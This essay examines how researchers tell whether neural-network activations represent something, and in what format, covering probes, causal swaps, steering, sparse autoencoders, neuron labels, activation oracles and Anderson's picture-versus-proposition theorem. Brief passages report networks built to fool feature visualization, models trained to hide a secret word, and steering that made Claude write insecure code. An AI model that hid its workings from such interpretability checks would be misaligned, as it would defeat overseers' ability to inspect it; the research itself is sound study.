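Figdor builds on Sober's *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (1982) to argue that these conditions are unnecessary. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody thinks it is a fallacy to ascribe the same activity to both whole and part. Psychologists do this too. Sutton and Barto (1981) described animals as anticipating and predicting in their model of learning, and suggested that the model might also apply to groups of neurons. Figdor thinks mathematical models make such descriptions legitimate because they provide a standard for when something really has the ability.

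The point about repetition is fair, but it doesn't make an unexplained viewer acceptable. An inner viewer doesn't have to be stupid, but one who sees exactly as a person does is harmless only if we can explain his seeing without yet another viewer. A mathematical model might provide that explanation, and so might Dennett's idiots.

Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object that psychological words make sense only when we apply them to whole people or animals, so it is nonsense to say that a part of the brain sees anything. Dennett replies that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of psychological abilities. The reply to the homunculus objection doesn't depend on who is right, since we can describe the routines for finding the cup without psychological words.

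Dennett himself doubted that the committee of homunculi would be neatly organized. A hierarchy of departments and sub-departments suits a program that someone has planned from the top down. Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, argued that evolution and learning are more opportunistic and use whatever parts are available, leaving many without a clear job of their own. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, listed the handling of the homunculus among the things he had changed his mind about. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that on his revised view, the hierarchy we get by dividing up a person's abilities may not match the one we get by starting from neurons. The same could easily be true of a trained network, because nobody assigned jobs to its units. We can be confident that the network contains no homunculus, but we shouldn't expect to find a separate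 component that acts as the mind's eye.

### Unplugging the display

Even if an inner picture needs no clever viewer, the system might not use it at all. In their commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, Janice Keenan and Richard Olson pointed out that all the information on a computer's screen is also somewhere else in the system. You can unplug the screen and the processing continues. If mental images are like this, nothing uses them, and it doesn't matter how simple a user could be.

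Kosslyn and his co-authors replied that their comparison had always included a processor that works on the display. A camera could point at the screen and send its signal to a pattern-recognising chip. We could then remove the camera and the screen and let the chip work directly on the array in the computer's memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the array was the real model of the mental image, and the picture on the monitor was only for human spectators. This is a good defence of the program, but we know that something in the program uses the array because people wrote it that way. For a brain or a trained network, researchers have to find out whether anything uses such an array.

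Another commentator, John Antrobus, suggested checking whether the array lets the system extract information that was not available to it in the earlier form, for example in long-term memory. A list of facts about a horse might not include whether its knees are higher than the tip of its tail, but an array would make the comparison easy. Antrobus thought that Kosslyn and his colleagues had not met this standard, because they had not compared their model with alternatives that compute the same answers without an image.

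Injuries sometimes damage the primary visual cortex, whose map of the visual field may be the brain's display. Some patients can still form mental images after such damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes people who have lost part of this cortex and have well-formed hallucinations in just the part of the visual field where they are now blind. Activity in the missing tissue can't be producing those hallucinations. However, these cases don't show that the map is unused in people whose cortex is intact, because a system can use a part while it has it and manage in another way when it doesn't.

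### Why not peek at the sharper array?

An early version of Kosslyn's program used two arrays, one a blurred version of the other, to explain why details disappear when an image shrinks and come back when it grows. Hinton objected, asking why the homunculus "doesn't peek at the clear image behind the scenes". The blurred array explains people's difficulties only if something prevents them from using the sharp one.

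Kosslyn and colleagues answered that they had dropped the second array right after the first version. They also used Hinton's words against his account of mental rotation, asking why *his* homunculus doesn't peek at the stored shapes.

Dropping the second array does not fully answer Hinton's question, because the coordinates in long-term memory are still more precise than a small image drawn from them. The theory still needs to explain why later processes can't get what they need from the coordinates. Kosslyn answered a similar question about shape by saying that the coordinates are relative to the viewer, so two lists for the same shape in different orientations do not match directly. This gives a reason, but it depends on the system having no procedure for converting one list into the other.

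The issue is pressing for transformers because the residual stream usually keeps what earlier layers have added. If a researcher finds something like a picture of the table in layer twelve, the list of coordinates from which the network computed it may still be in the stream, and layer thirteen may use the list instead of the picture.

### Consumers instead of observers

Consumer-based theories of representation reject step 1 of the objection. They hold that a state represents something because of how its consumer, a later process in the same system, uses it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known theory of this kind in the 1980s, gives the example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger. Other beavers then take cover. The slap means that there is danger because taking cover normally does them good only if there is. They don't have to look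 at an inner picture of a predator or work out what the slap means. The slap can also be wrong, for instance if a falling branch startled the beaver.

Nicholas Shea's theory also starts from what representations do for a system, but it puts more weight on their relation to the world. To represent something, a state must correlate with it or share its structure, and this relation must help explain how the system succeeds at its task. Shea allows learning as well as evolution to determine the task, so an artificial network can have representations. A common complaint about such theories is that they count too many things as representations. For example, the switch in a thermostat might count as the consumer of a bent metal strip, which would make the strip a representation.

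Kosslyn and colleagues were already close to this view when they said that an array depicts only in relation to the processes that interpret it. In his commentary, Philip Johnson-Laird noted that a list in a computer can serve as data for a procedure or as a procedure itself, and that these differ in function rather than form. This view also makes the boxer less puzzling. The drawing shows how to stand if a pupil copies the stance, and how not to stand if the pupil uses it as an example of what to avoid.

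### Where is the consumer in a network?

It is easy to tell which beaver slaps the water and which ones take cover, but much harder to tell which part of a neural network produces a representation and which part consumes it. The next layer is the obvious candidate for the consumer of an activation because it receives the activation as input. In many networks, though, every unit in a layer receives every number from the layer before, so if receiving a number were enough, nearly every number would have a consumer. That would include numbers that make no difference to what the network does, which may happen because the weights on them are close to zero or because later layers cancel their effect.

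An attention head is a more promising candidate, because it takes in only what its own matrices extract. Suppose the residual stream at the word "plate" contained the forty cells of the cup grid. One head might pass the cells on in order, so that a later layer could compare neighbours. Another might add them up and get 12, the number of filled cells, which would be the same however the cells were arranged. The same activation could then be a picture for one consumer and a quantity for another, so its format would depend on which consumer we mean.

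The network's output matters because it connects internal states to the task. Training adjusts the weights according to how good the output is. If a state helps the network give correct answers about the table, and training has preserved it for that reason, there is a basis for applying Shea's theory. But we can't determine the state's format from the output alone.

It seems best to look for the whole route, in which an identifiable component takes in the state and what it does with the state affects the output. Researchers will still have some freedom in where they draw the component's boundaries, for example around one attention head or around several that work together.

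### The researcher as observer

A researcher outside the network can also see and interpret what it represents, by recording an activation, decoding it with a probe and looking at the result on a screen. Similarly, a mechanic who opens the bonnet of the fool's car can watch the road on the little television inside, even though the engine doesn't use the image and is at most warmed by the set.

In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami argues that neuroscientists are in the mechanic's position without noticing it. When they examine trains of spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons, and infer what is happening inside or outside the body, they act as proxies for the homunculi that their theories imply. The neuroscientist Romain Brette has criticised the metaphor of a "neural code" on similar grounds. An experimenter can work out which spikes go with which stimulus by looking at both, whereas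 the rest of the brain has only the spikes.

*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a brain area where what researchers can read may differ from what the rest of the brain reads. The fusiform face area got its name because it responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Other researchers found that it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird-watchers. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues used the pattern of activity in this supposedly face-selective area to distinguish cats, scissors and chairs. So a researcher can read "scissors" in the face area, but this doesn't show that any other part of the brain does. Poldrack also notes that there is no single correct way to reduce such activity to a few dimensions. Neuroscientists call the results "representational spaces", but researchers choose these spaces, and the brain may not use them.

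Poldrack nevertheless argues that the states of brains and artificial networks are genuine representations. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat in a hat. With 1,542,984 pixels and 256 possible levels of grey for each, there are 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible images of that size. No system could memorise what to do with each of them, so a system that copes with new images must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. This is a good reason to think that some internal states are representations, but it doesn't show that the states a researcher has decoded are among them, or what format the representations have.

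Neuroscientists may often mean something weaker by "representation". In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery described their survey of about 800 philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. The neuroscientists were extremely unwilling to say that brain activity *mis*represents something. Machery compared their use of the word to the way smoke is a sign of fire. Smoke can't misrepresent a fire the way a map can misrepresent a city, though people can draw the wrong conclusion from smoke. Rosa Cao, another participant, saw no harm in the weaker use as long as nobody treats it as an explanation of mental representation.

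To show that a network itself reads a state, researchers need evidence about how that state affects later processing. Dennett gives an example in which decoding alone would mislead them. A statistical analysis finds a unit that is on whenever the subject is dogs, so the researchers label it the DOG unit. When they disable it, the network still recognises dogs almost as well as before. When they keep it and disable the units that looked like noise, the network stops working. This test can't prove that the network ignores the DOG unit, because several units may contribute to the same function. But it does show that the label reflects what researchers can decode more than what the network needs.

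An intervention is more informative if it changes what the state is thought to represent. Suppose a probe finds that an activation represents the cup as to the left of the plate. If researchers change the activation to represent "right", the network should answer as if the cup were on the right, and do the same in other tasks that depend on where the cup is. If the network only makes more mistakes, they have damaged something without showing what it represents. The network's ordinary errors are also useful, because when the probe finds "right" although the cup is on the left, the network should tend to answer "right" too.

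Even then, the component that uses the state might be responding only to a single left-or-right signal. The state would be a picture to that component only if the component used the arrangement of the state's parts, for example by comparing neighbouring cells, and a proposition only if the component responded to which object fills which place in the relation.

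## How do researchers show that an activation represents something?

Researchers can record any activation in a neural network, or replace it with a different number and run the network again. Recording is easier, but it mainly shows what a researcher can learn from the activation, while replacing the activation can show what the network does with it.

### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether an activation represents that there is a cup on the table. They run the network on many inputs, some with a cup and some without, and record the activation *h* each time. Then they train a probe, a small separate model, to predict the cup from *h*. The simplest common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

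P(cup | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training the probe sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* but does not change the network. The researchers then test the probe on new inputs. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts that there is a cup.

A probe that does well on new inputs has found information about the cup in the activations, unless it learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a fixed random label, so "cup" might always be 7 and "plate" always 2. These labels played no part in the network's training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy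 on the control task from accuracy on the real task, which was naming each word's part of speech. When the probe was itself a small neural network, it did almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones. A linear probe was about as accurate as the neural network probe on the real task but much less accurate on the control task, so its success is better evidence about what the activations represent.

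A score always depends on both the probe and the activation. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the type of classifier affects how good an activation seems, and that details such as the starting values for the classifier's training can too.

Probes also leave the content uncertain, because the researchers supply the labels. If every cup in the photographs stood on a saucer, a probe for cups might be detecting saucers. Probes show even less about format, since a linear probe reduces the whole activation to one number, which doesn't show how the activation's parts are arranged.

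### A network with two numbers

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It computes a logical "and". Suppose its job is to decide whether a table is set, which takes both a cup and a plate. The input *x*₁ is 1 if there is a cup and 0 if not, and *x*₂ does the same for the plate. The activation has two numbers:

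h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂
h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network answers "set" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is greater than zero.

| On the table | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | not set |
| Plate only | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | not set |
| Cup only | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | not set |
| Both | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | set |

A probe could detect the cup from the first unit, h₁, alone. The rules "there is a cup if h₁ is above 0.3" and "there is a plate if h₂ is above 0.6" are both right in all four cases. It would be natural to call h₁ the cup unit and h₂ the plate unit.

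We can test the labels by running the network on a table with only a plate, but replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value when both objects are there. If h₁ carries the information about the cup to the rest of the network, the answer should change to "set". The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "not set". A cup also adds 0.34 to the second unit, which the swap left out, so the label was wrong even though the probe never made a mistake.

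A better probe combines both units in the sum 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which is 1 when there is a cup and 0 when there isn't (ignoring rounding). Adding (0.94, 0.34) to the plate-only activation swaps this quantity. The result is (0.60, 1.28), exactly the activation for a cup and a plate, and the network answers "set". A direction across both units therefore represents the cup. Geiger and colleagues found it by rotating the activation by 20 degrees, which undoes the rotation in the network's weights.

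After that rotation, the activation for a set table is (1, 1). We could call this a picture with two filled cells or two statements joined by "and". The swap gives no reason to prefer either description.

### Ablation, steering and larger swaps

Swapping is one of three common interventions. Another is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. If the network then fails at something, it probably needed that part. If it still succeeds, the result is less conclusive, as with Dennett's DOG unit. Researchers also learn little from ablation about what the part represents. In the two-number network, setting either unit to zero stops the network from ever answering "set". This shows that both units matter, but not which one has more to do with the cup.

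In steering, researchers add activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic, an AI company, boosted a direction linked to the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model Claude, and the model worked the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reports that boosting a direction linked to "unsafe code" made Claude write a program with a security flaw, and suppressing it made the code harmless. These results show that the directions can control behaviour, but not whether the bridge direction represents the bridge or is closer to an instruction to mention it.

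Steering can also push an activation to values it never normally takes, a problem *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses for interventions in general. In the table-setting network, adding 1.5 times the cup direction when the table is empty brings the sum to 1.5 × 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.12. The network then outputs "set", although there is neither a cup nor a plate. Someone who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the direction represents a set table.

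Swapping partly avoids this, because the new value comes from a real input. But in a large network nobody can work out the right direction by hand, so Geiger and colleagues search for it using distributed alignment search. They first write down a simple algorithm that the network might be using, with its intermediate steps as variables. They choose two inputs and work out what the algorithm would output for the first if one variable had its value from the second. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they train a rotation of the activation so that replacing a few of the rotated numbers with those from the second input makes the network produce that output. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to the language model Alpaca and also learns how many numbers to swap, which researchers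 previously had to find by trial and error.

In one experiment, a network received four objects and had to output true if the objects matched within both the first pair and the second, or within neither. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, while A, B, C, C is false. The obvious algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. With the best settings, swaps along rotated directions produced the output this algorithm predicts every time, while swaps of whole units did so at most 73 per cent of the time.

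In another, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", because every taxi is a car. They found a part of the activation that seemed to represent whether the word in the first sentence entails the word that replaces it in the second. Swapping this part also had the predicted effect every time.

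Then they looked inside the parts they had found. The entailment part split almost perfectly into one part for each word, scoring about 97 per cent. The part that had seemed to represent "taxi entails car" stored "taxi" and "car" side by side, so that later layers could work out the relation. They could not split the equality part this way. When they looked in it for the identity of the first object, they got about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

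This second step does bear on format, because it tests whether the vehicle has separable parts and what each one does. Neither state is a proposition by Anderson's criteria. The first has parts for the words but no part for the relation between them, and the second represents a relation but has no parts for the things related. Even perfect scores in the first step would not have revealed this difference.

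The search can score well even on a network that hasn't learned the task, much as a probe can score well on a control task. Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, which solved the equality task no better than chance. It found nothing in small networks, but scores rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there were so many random mechanisms to choose from. A high score in a large model is therefore stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained one. Another algorithm might also score just as well, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether explanations of this kind are unique.

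### Harding's three conditions

Harding's three conditions for representation, which come from *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023), each call for different evidence.

- Information: a probe that beats its control task can show that a pattern of activations carries information about a property of the input.
- Use: ablation gives some evidence that the system uses this information for its task, and a swap with the predicted effect gives much better evidence.
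- Misrepresentation: researchers can test whether the pattern can be wrong by making it wrong, or by checking whether it is wrong when the network makes an ordinary mistake.

The cup direction in the two-number network meets all three. Its value is 1 when there is a cup, the network can't answer correctly without it, and when we set it to 1 for a table with only a plate, the network makes the mistake we would expect if it represented a cup as present.

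The third condition is the most disputed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why carrying information may not be enough to make misrepresentation possible. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that there is a cup only if there is one, so it can't carry false information. Other accounts may be less strict. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out its own criteria for when a model has beliefs, finds the condition redundant. Harding includes it because representing things correctly should explain success and misrepresenting them should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* leaves the condition out and replies that neither explains anything alone.

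Apparent errors can still reveal that a state has the wrong label, even though that reply may be right about the definition. If a state labelled "cup" turns on for a saucer and the network then treats the scene as containing a saucer, the state probably represents saucers.

It is harder to establish whether a language model's states can represent cups or only what people write about cups. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this is far from trivial, because such a model is connected to the world only indirectly, through texts and photographs people have made. It is also unclear whether training a network is the kind of learning that gives a state the function of representing something. Passing Harding's tests would not settle either question. None of the three conditions concerns format, so a grid and a formula could both meet them.

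### Which parts should researchers test?

Both classic tests for format require knowing what the parts of a vehicle are. Kosslyn's test is whether each part stands for a part of the object, and Anderson's is whether the predicate and its arguments have separate parts. The obvious parts of an activation are its individual numbers, which are the outputs of units usually called neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things.

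For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two neurons could store three features as (1, 0) for a cup, (−0.5, 0.87) for a plate and (−0.5, −0.87) for a fork. Each object is easy to recognise alone, though neither neuron responds to only one of them. If all three are present, their activations add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty table, so the scheme works only if the features rarely occur together.

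Sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover such directions. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *f* and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimizes |h − ĥ|² + λ Σfᵢ. The first term is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate, and the second keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so that each activation is a combination of a few features. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one candidate feature. Anthropic (2023) used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into thousands of features.

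The features are only candidates, because training doesn't test whether the network uses them. Researchers still have to name each feature from the inputs that turn it on and then test it, for example by steering. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how confidence in the features fell in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to vaguely religious text or to text with no logical connection to God. The usual summary scores also can't reliably distinguish features that a network has learned from patterns that an autoencoder would find in a network with random weights.

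In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car unit a famous example of a polysemantic neuron. He now thinks the unit detects a pointed V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell. Cammarata thinks most neurons that look polysemantic started with one idea and expanded from it. One first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

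In his audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these outputs have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as one thing. They are not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that his team could interpret in 2023, because that figure was for a different model, GPT-2 XL. In a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent.

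IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. The question is hard to settle because a clever enough description could unite almost any set of inputs. The same neuron could represent "V shape", "cats and cars" or "pointy things". Cammarata writes, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Saying that a neuron has one meaning could also be more a claim about the observer, unless the description of that meaning predicts something new.

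A later Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested such predictions in another Qwen model. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of the model's neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish passages that would make a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run of the network increased its average error in predicting text by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

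In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. These inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description based on them did not mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

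Labeling a neuron by what the rest of the network gets from it is close to the consumer's view of representation. It also helps with Nanda's complaint, because a researcher can't make an output look unified by finding a clever description of the inputs. But it does not make single neurons sufficient. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. In *Part 2* of their work, single neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

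Neurons now look like a much better starting point than they did in 2023. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description of a model's computation using neurons can be as sparse as one using autoencoder features. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, and think researchers should choose the division that suits their purpose. That seems right for predicting or controlling a model. Researchers have less freedom when they study the format of a representation, because the parts that matter are the ones a later component responds to separately. In the two-number network, a later component responds separately to the rotated directions for the cup and the plate, but not to the individual neurons.

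### Tools that make pictures

Some tools show an activation as an image. Feature visualization, for example, starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes them to make a chosen neuron more active. It searches for the image *x* that maximises a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the neuron's activation and λR(x) is a penalty for images that look like noise. The resulting images often contain recognisable eyes, fur or wheels.

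However, feature visualization would produce a picture whatever format the network used. A neuron in an image-labelling network might be on when a cup is to the left of a plate and off otherwise. Its output is a single number with no parts, but the method would probably show something like a cup beside a plate. The shapes in the picture come from the search over pixels, which has to produce an image because the network takes images as input. The picture is evidence of what turns the neuron on, so at best it indicates the representation's content, not its format.

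Generated images can also mislead researchers about what a unit represents. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an introductory article by AISafety.info, considers whether the cat-and-car unit might respond to some shared property such as sleekness. If so, images generated to activate it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. They contained only cats and cars, which the article treats as evidence that the unit mixes unrelated concepts. If Cammarata is right about the V shape, the images did contain a shared property, but researchers missed it because they were looking for a shared kind of object.

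In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks that behaved normally on natural photographs but produced whatever pictures the researchers chose under feature visualization. This worked because the networks could send natural photographs and the artificial images generated during visualization along different paths. The researchers also found that ordinary networks process these two kinds of images quite differently. A visualization may therefore show what a neuron responds to under conditions that never occur in the network's normal use.

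### Tools that make sentences

Other tools, such as the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, turn an activation into a list of words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that such lists need further evidence, for instance that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. Because the J-lens can only output words, it will always show a neuron's contribution as a word such as "John", whether the contribution concerns the name, a person or neither.

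Activation oracles answer in whole sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a further-trained copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder for each activation. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*:

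h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The formula keeps the direction of *v* but discards its length. The oracle treats (1, 1) and (2, 2) the same, so it can't report anything the model stores only in an activation's length.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about another model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the ones the activations came from. The researchers then tested it on models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is good evidence that it was reading the activations, because the word was not in the text and the oracle was a copy of the original model, which had never learned the secret.

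An oracle can give a fluent answer that is wrong, and until recently its answers came with no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The best was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one, which also made it more accurate. This method requires researchers to know the possible answers beforehand, as they must with a probe. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the activation may still contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

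Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the method's problems, along with a confound they call text inversion. An activation often contains enough information to reconstruct much of the text that produced it. Suppose an oracle receives activations from a film review and outputs that the review is positive. It may have reconstructed the words "a joy from start to finish" and classified them as positive itself, in which case the examined model might never have represented the review as positive.

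*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. One model reconstructs the text from an activation, and a second model answers questions about the reconstruction without seeing the activation. Across six kinds of text, this method recovered the general meaning up to 17.1 percentage points better than the best rival method, and details up to 9.3 points better. Researchers can read and check the reconstruction, and it is clear that the second model produces the answer.

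The same caution applies when an oracle reads an activation correctly. If we trained an oracle on the forty cells of the cup grid and asked where the cup was, it could learn to answer "The cup is to the left of the plate." That sentence would be true and would have a subject and a predicate, even though the oracle got it from a picture.

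## Can any experiment tell a picture from a description?

An oracle could learn to describe the cup grid in sentences because a procedure exists for converting the grid into sentences. In 1978 Anderson argued that such procedures are a problem for the imagery debate. If pictures and propositions can each be converted into the other, a theory that people think in pictures and a theory that they think in propositions can predict the same behaviour, including reaction times.

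Anderson argued that a representation predicts nothing until someone says what processes use it. Kosslyn and his colleague James Pomerantz had compared a map with a chart of the distances between cities. They thought the map was better for checking whether three cities lie on a straight line, and the chart was better for finding the length of a flight from New York to Miami via Los Angeles. Anderson replied that the first problem is easy to solve with the chart, because three cities are on a line if two of the distances add up to the third. Someone who is bad at adding but has a string marked in miles might prefer the map for the second problem. Experiments therefore test a representation together with the processes that use it.

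### The proof

Anderson's models have three kinds of process. An encoding E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation I, a transformation T turns one representation into another, and a response rule D turns a representation into a response.

Suppose a rival theory uses representations of a different kind, with its own encoding E\*. Let f be a map that gives each representation in the first theory its own partner in the second, and suppose that a program could compute f in both directions. The partners also have to match what the two theories assign to the same stimulus, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)). Then we can define the rival's other two processes as

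T\* = f·T·f⁻¹
D\* = D·f⁻¹

These formulas read from right to left. T\* translates a representation back into the first format, applies T, and translates the result into the second format. If T turns I into J, then T\* turns f(I) into f(J), and D\* gives the same response to f(J) as D gives to J. Every step in one model has a counterpart in the other, so the two models always give the same response.

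T\* seems to need three operations where T needs one, so it should be slower. Anderson replied that nobody knew how fast the brain's basic operations are, so a theorist may assume the second model carries them out faster.

### Turning an L

A small example shows what the formula does. The grid on the left contains an L, and the grid on the right contains the same L after a quarter turn clockwise:

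```
1 0 0        1 1 1
1 0 0        1 0 0
1 1 0        0 0 0
```

T moves whatever is in row r, column c to row c, column 4 − r. For instance, the 1 at the end of the L's foot moves from row 3, column 2 to row 2, column 1.

Four statements could represent the same shape: FILLED(1,1), FILLED(2,1), FILLED(3,1) and FILLED(3,2). Each has a predicate and arguments and is true or false. f reads the statements off the grid, and f⁻¹ draws the grid from the statements. Taken literally, T\* draws the grid, turns it and reads off the new statements, which are FILLED(1,3), FILLED(1,2), FILLED(1,1) and FILLED(2,1). Replacing each pair (r, c) with (c, 4 − r) gives the same statements without drawing anything. If the response rule is to output "yes" when the top right corner is filled, both models output "yes".

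Matching the times is harder. Suppose the grid model spends 10 milliseconds on each of its nine cells, so any turn takes 90 milliseconds. The list model has four statements to change, so it takes the same time if it spends 22.5 milliseconds on each. But at that rate, a shape with six filled cells takes the list model 135 milliseconds, while the grid model still takes 90. To match the grid model, the list model would have to spend only 15 milliseconds per statement on the larger shape. The theorem allows this, but it would be odd for a system to spend longer on each statement when it has fewer to change.

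Anderson's own example was the letter R in experiments by Cooper and Shepard, in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture model, the letter is a grid that turns by a small angle at a time until it is upright, and the response depends on how well its cells match those of a stored R. The propositional model describes the letter's strokes, with statements such as HALF-CIRCLE(S6, P2, P4) for the bowl and LENGTH(S2, 20) for part of the upright. Five more statements give the directions of the letter's other key points from P3, a point in the middle of the upright. To turn the letter 30 degrees anticlockwise, the model adds 30 to each of them:

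| Point | Upright | After the turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1, top of the upright | 90° | 120° |
| P2, start of the bowl | 63° | 93° |
| P4, end of the bowl | 0° | 30° |
| P5, foot of the upright | 270° | 300° |
| P6, end of the leg | 315° | 345° |

Kosslyn and Pomerantz had objected that nothing would require a propositional system to rotate a letter gradually. Anderson pointed out that the same is true of a grid, since a computer can calculate a turn of 180 degrees as easily as a turn of one degree. The grid with the L, for example, made its quarter turn in a single step. The assumption that rotation happens in small steps explains why reaction times rise with the angle of rotation, and a theorist can add that assumption to either format.

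Anderson did not conclude that experiments are useless. They can prove a model wrong, and they then prove all its equivalents wrong too.

### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and identified five claims as fallacies. Two concern the proof and what it shows: that behaviour cannot distinguish the models, and that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The other three are that a propositional model deserves as much credit as an image model if it can account for the same data, that propositional descriptions make parsimonious models, and that image models are useless for research until they are fully defined.

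The objection about the invertible function seems the most damaging. If a description stores only LEFT-OF(cup, plate), many different grids correspond to it, so the original grid can't be recovered from it. The two models will behave differently, because only the one with the grid can answer how far apart the cup and plate are. To imitate a picture, a description has to include everything in the picture. Experiments can therefore rule out the sparse descriptions that many people have in mind when they think of propositions, even if they can't rule out a complete one.

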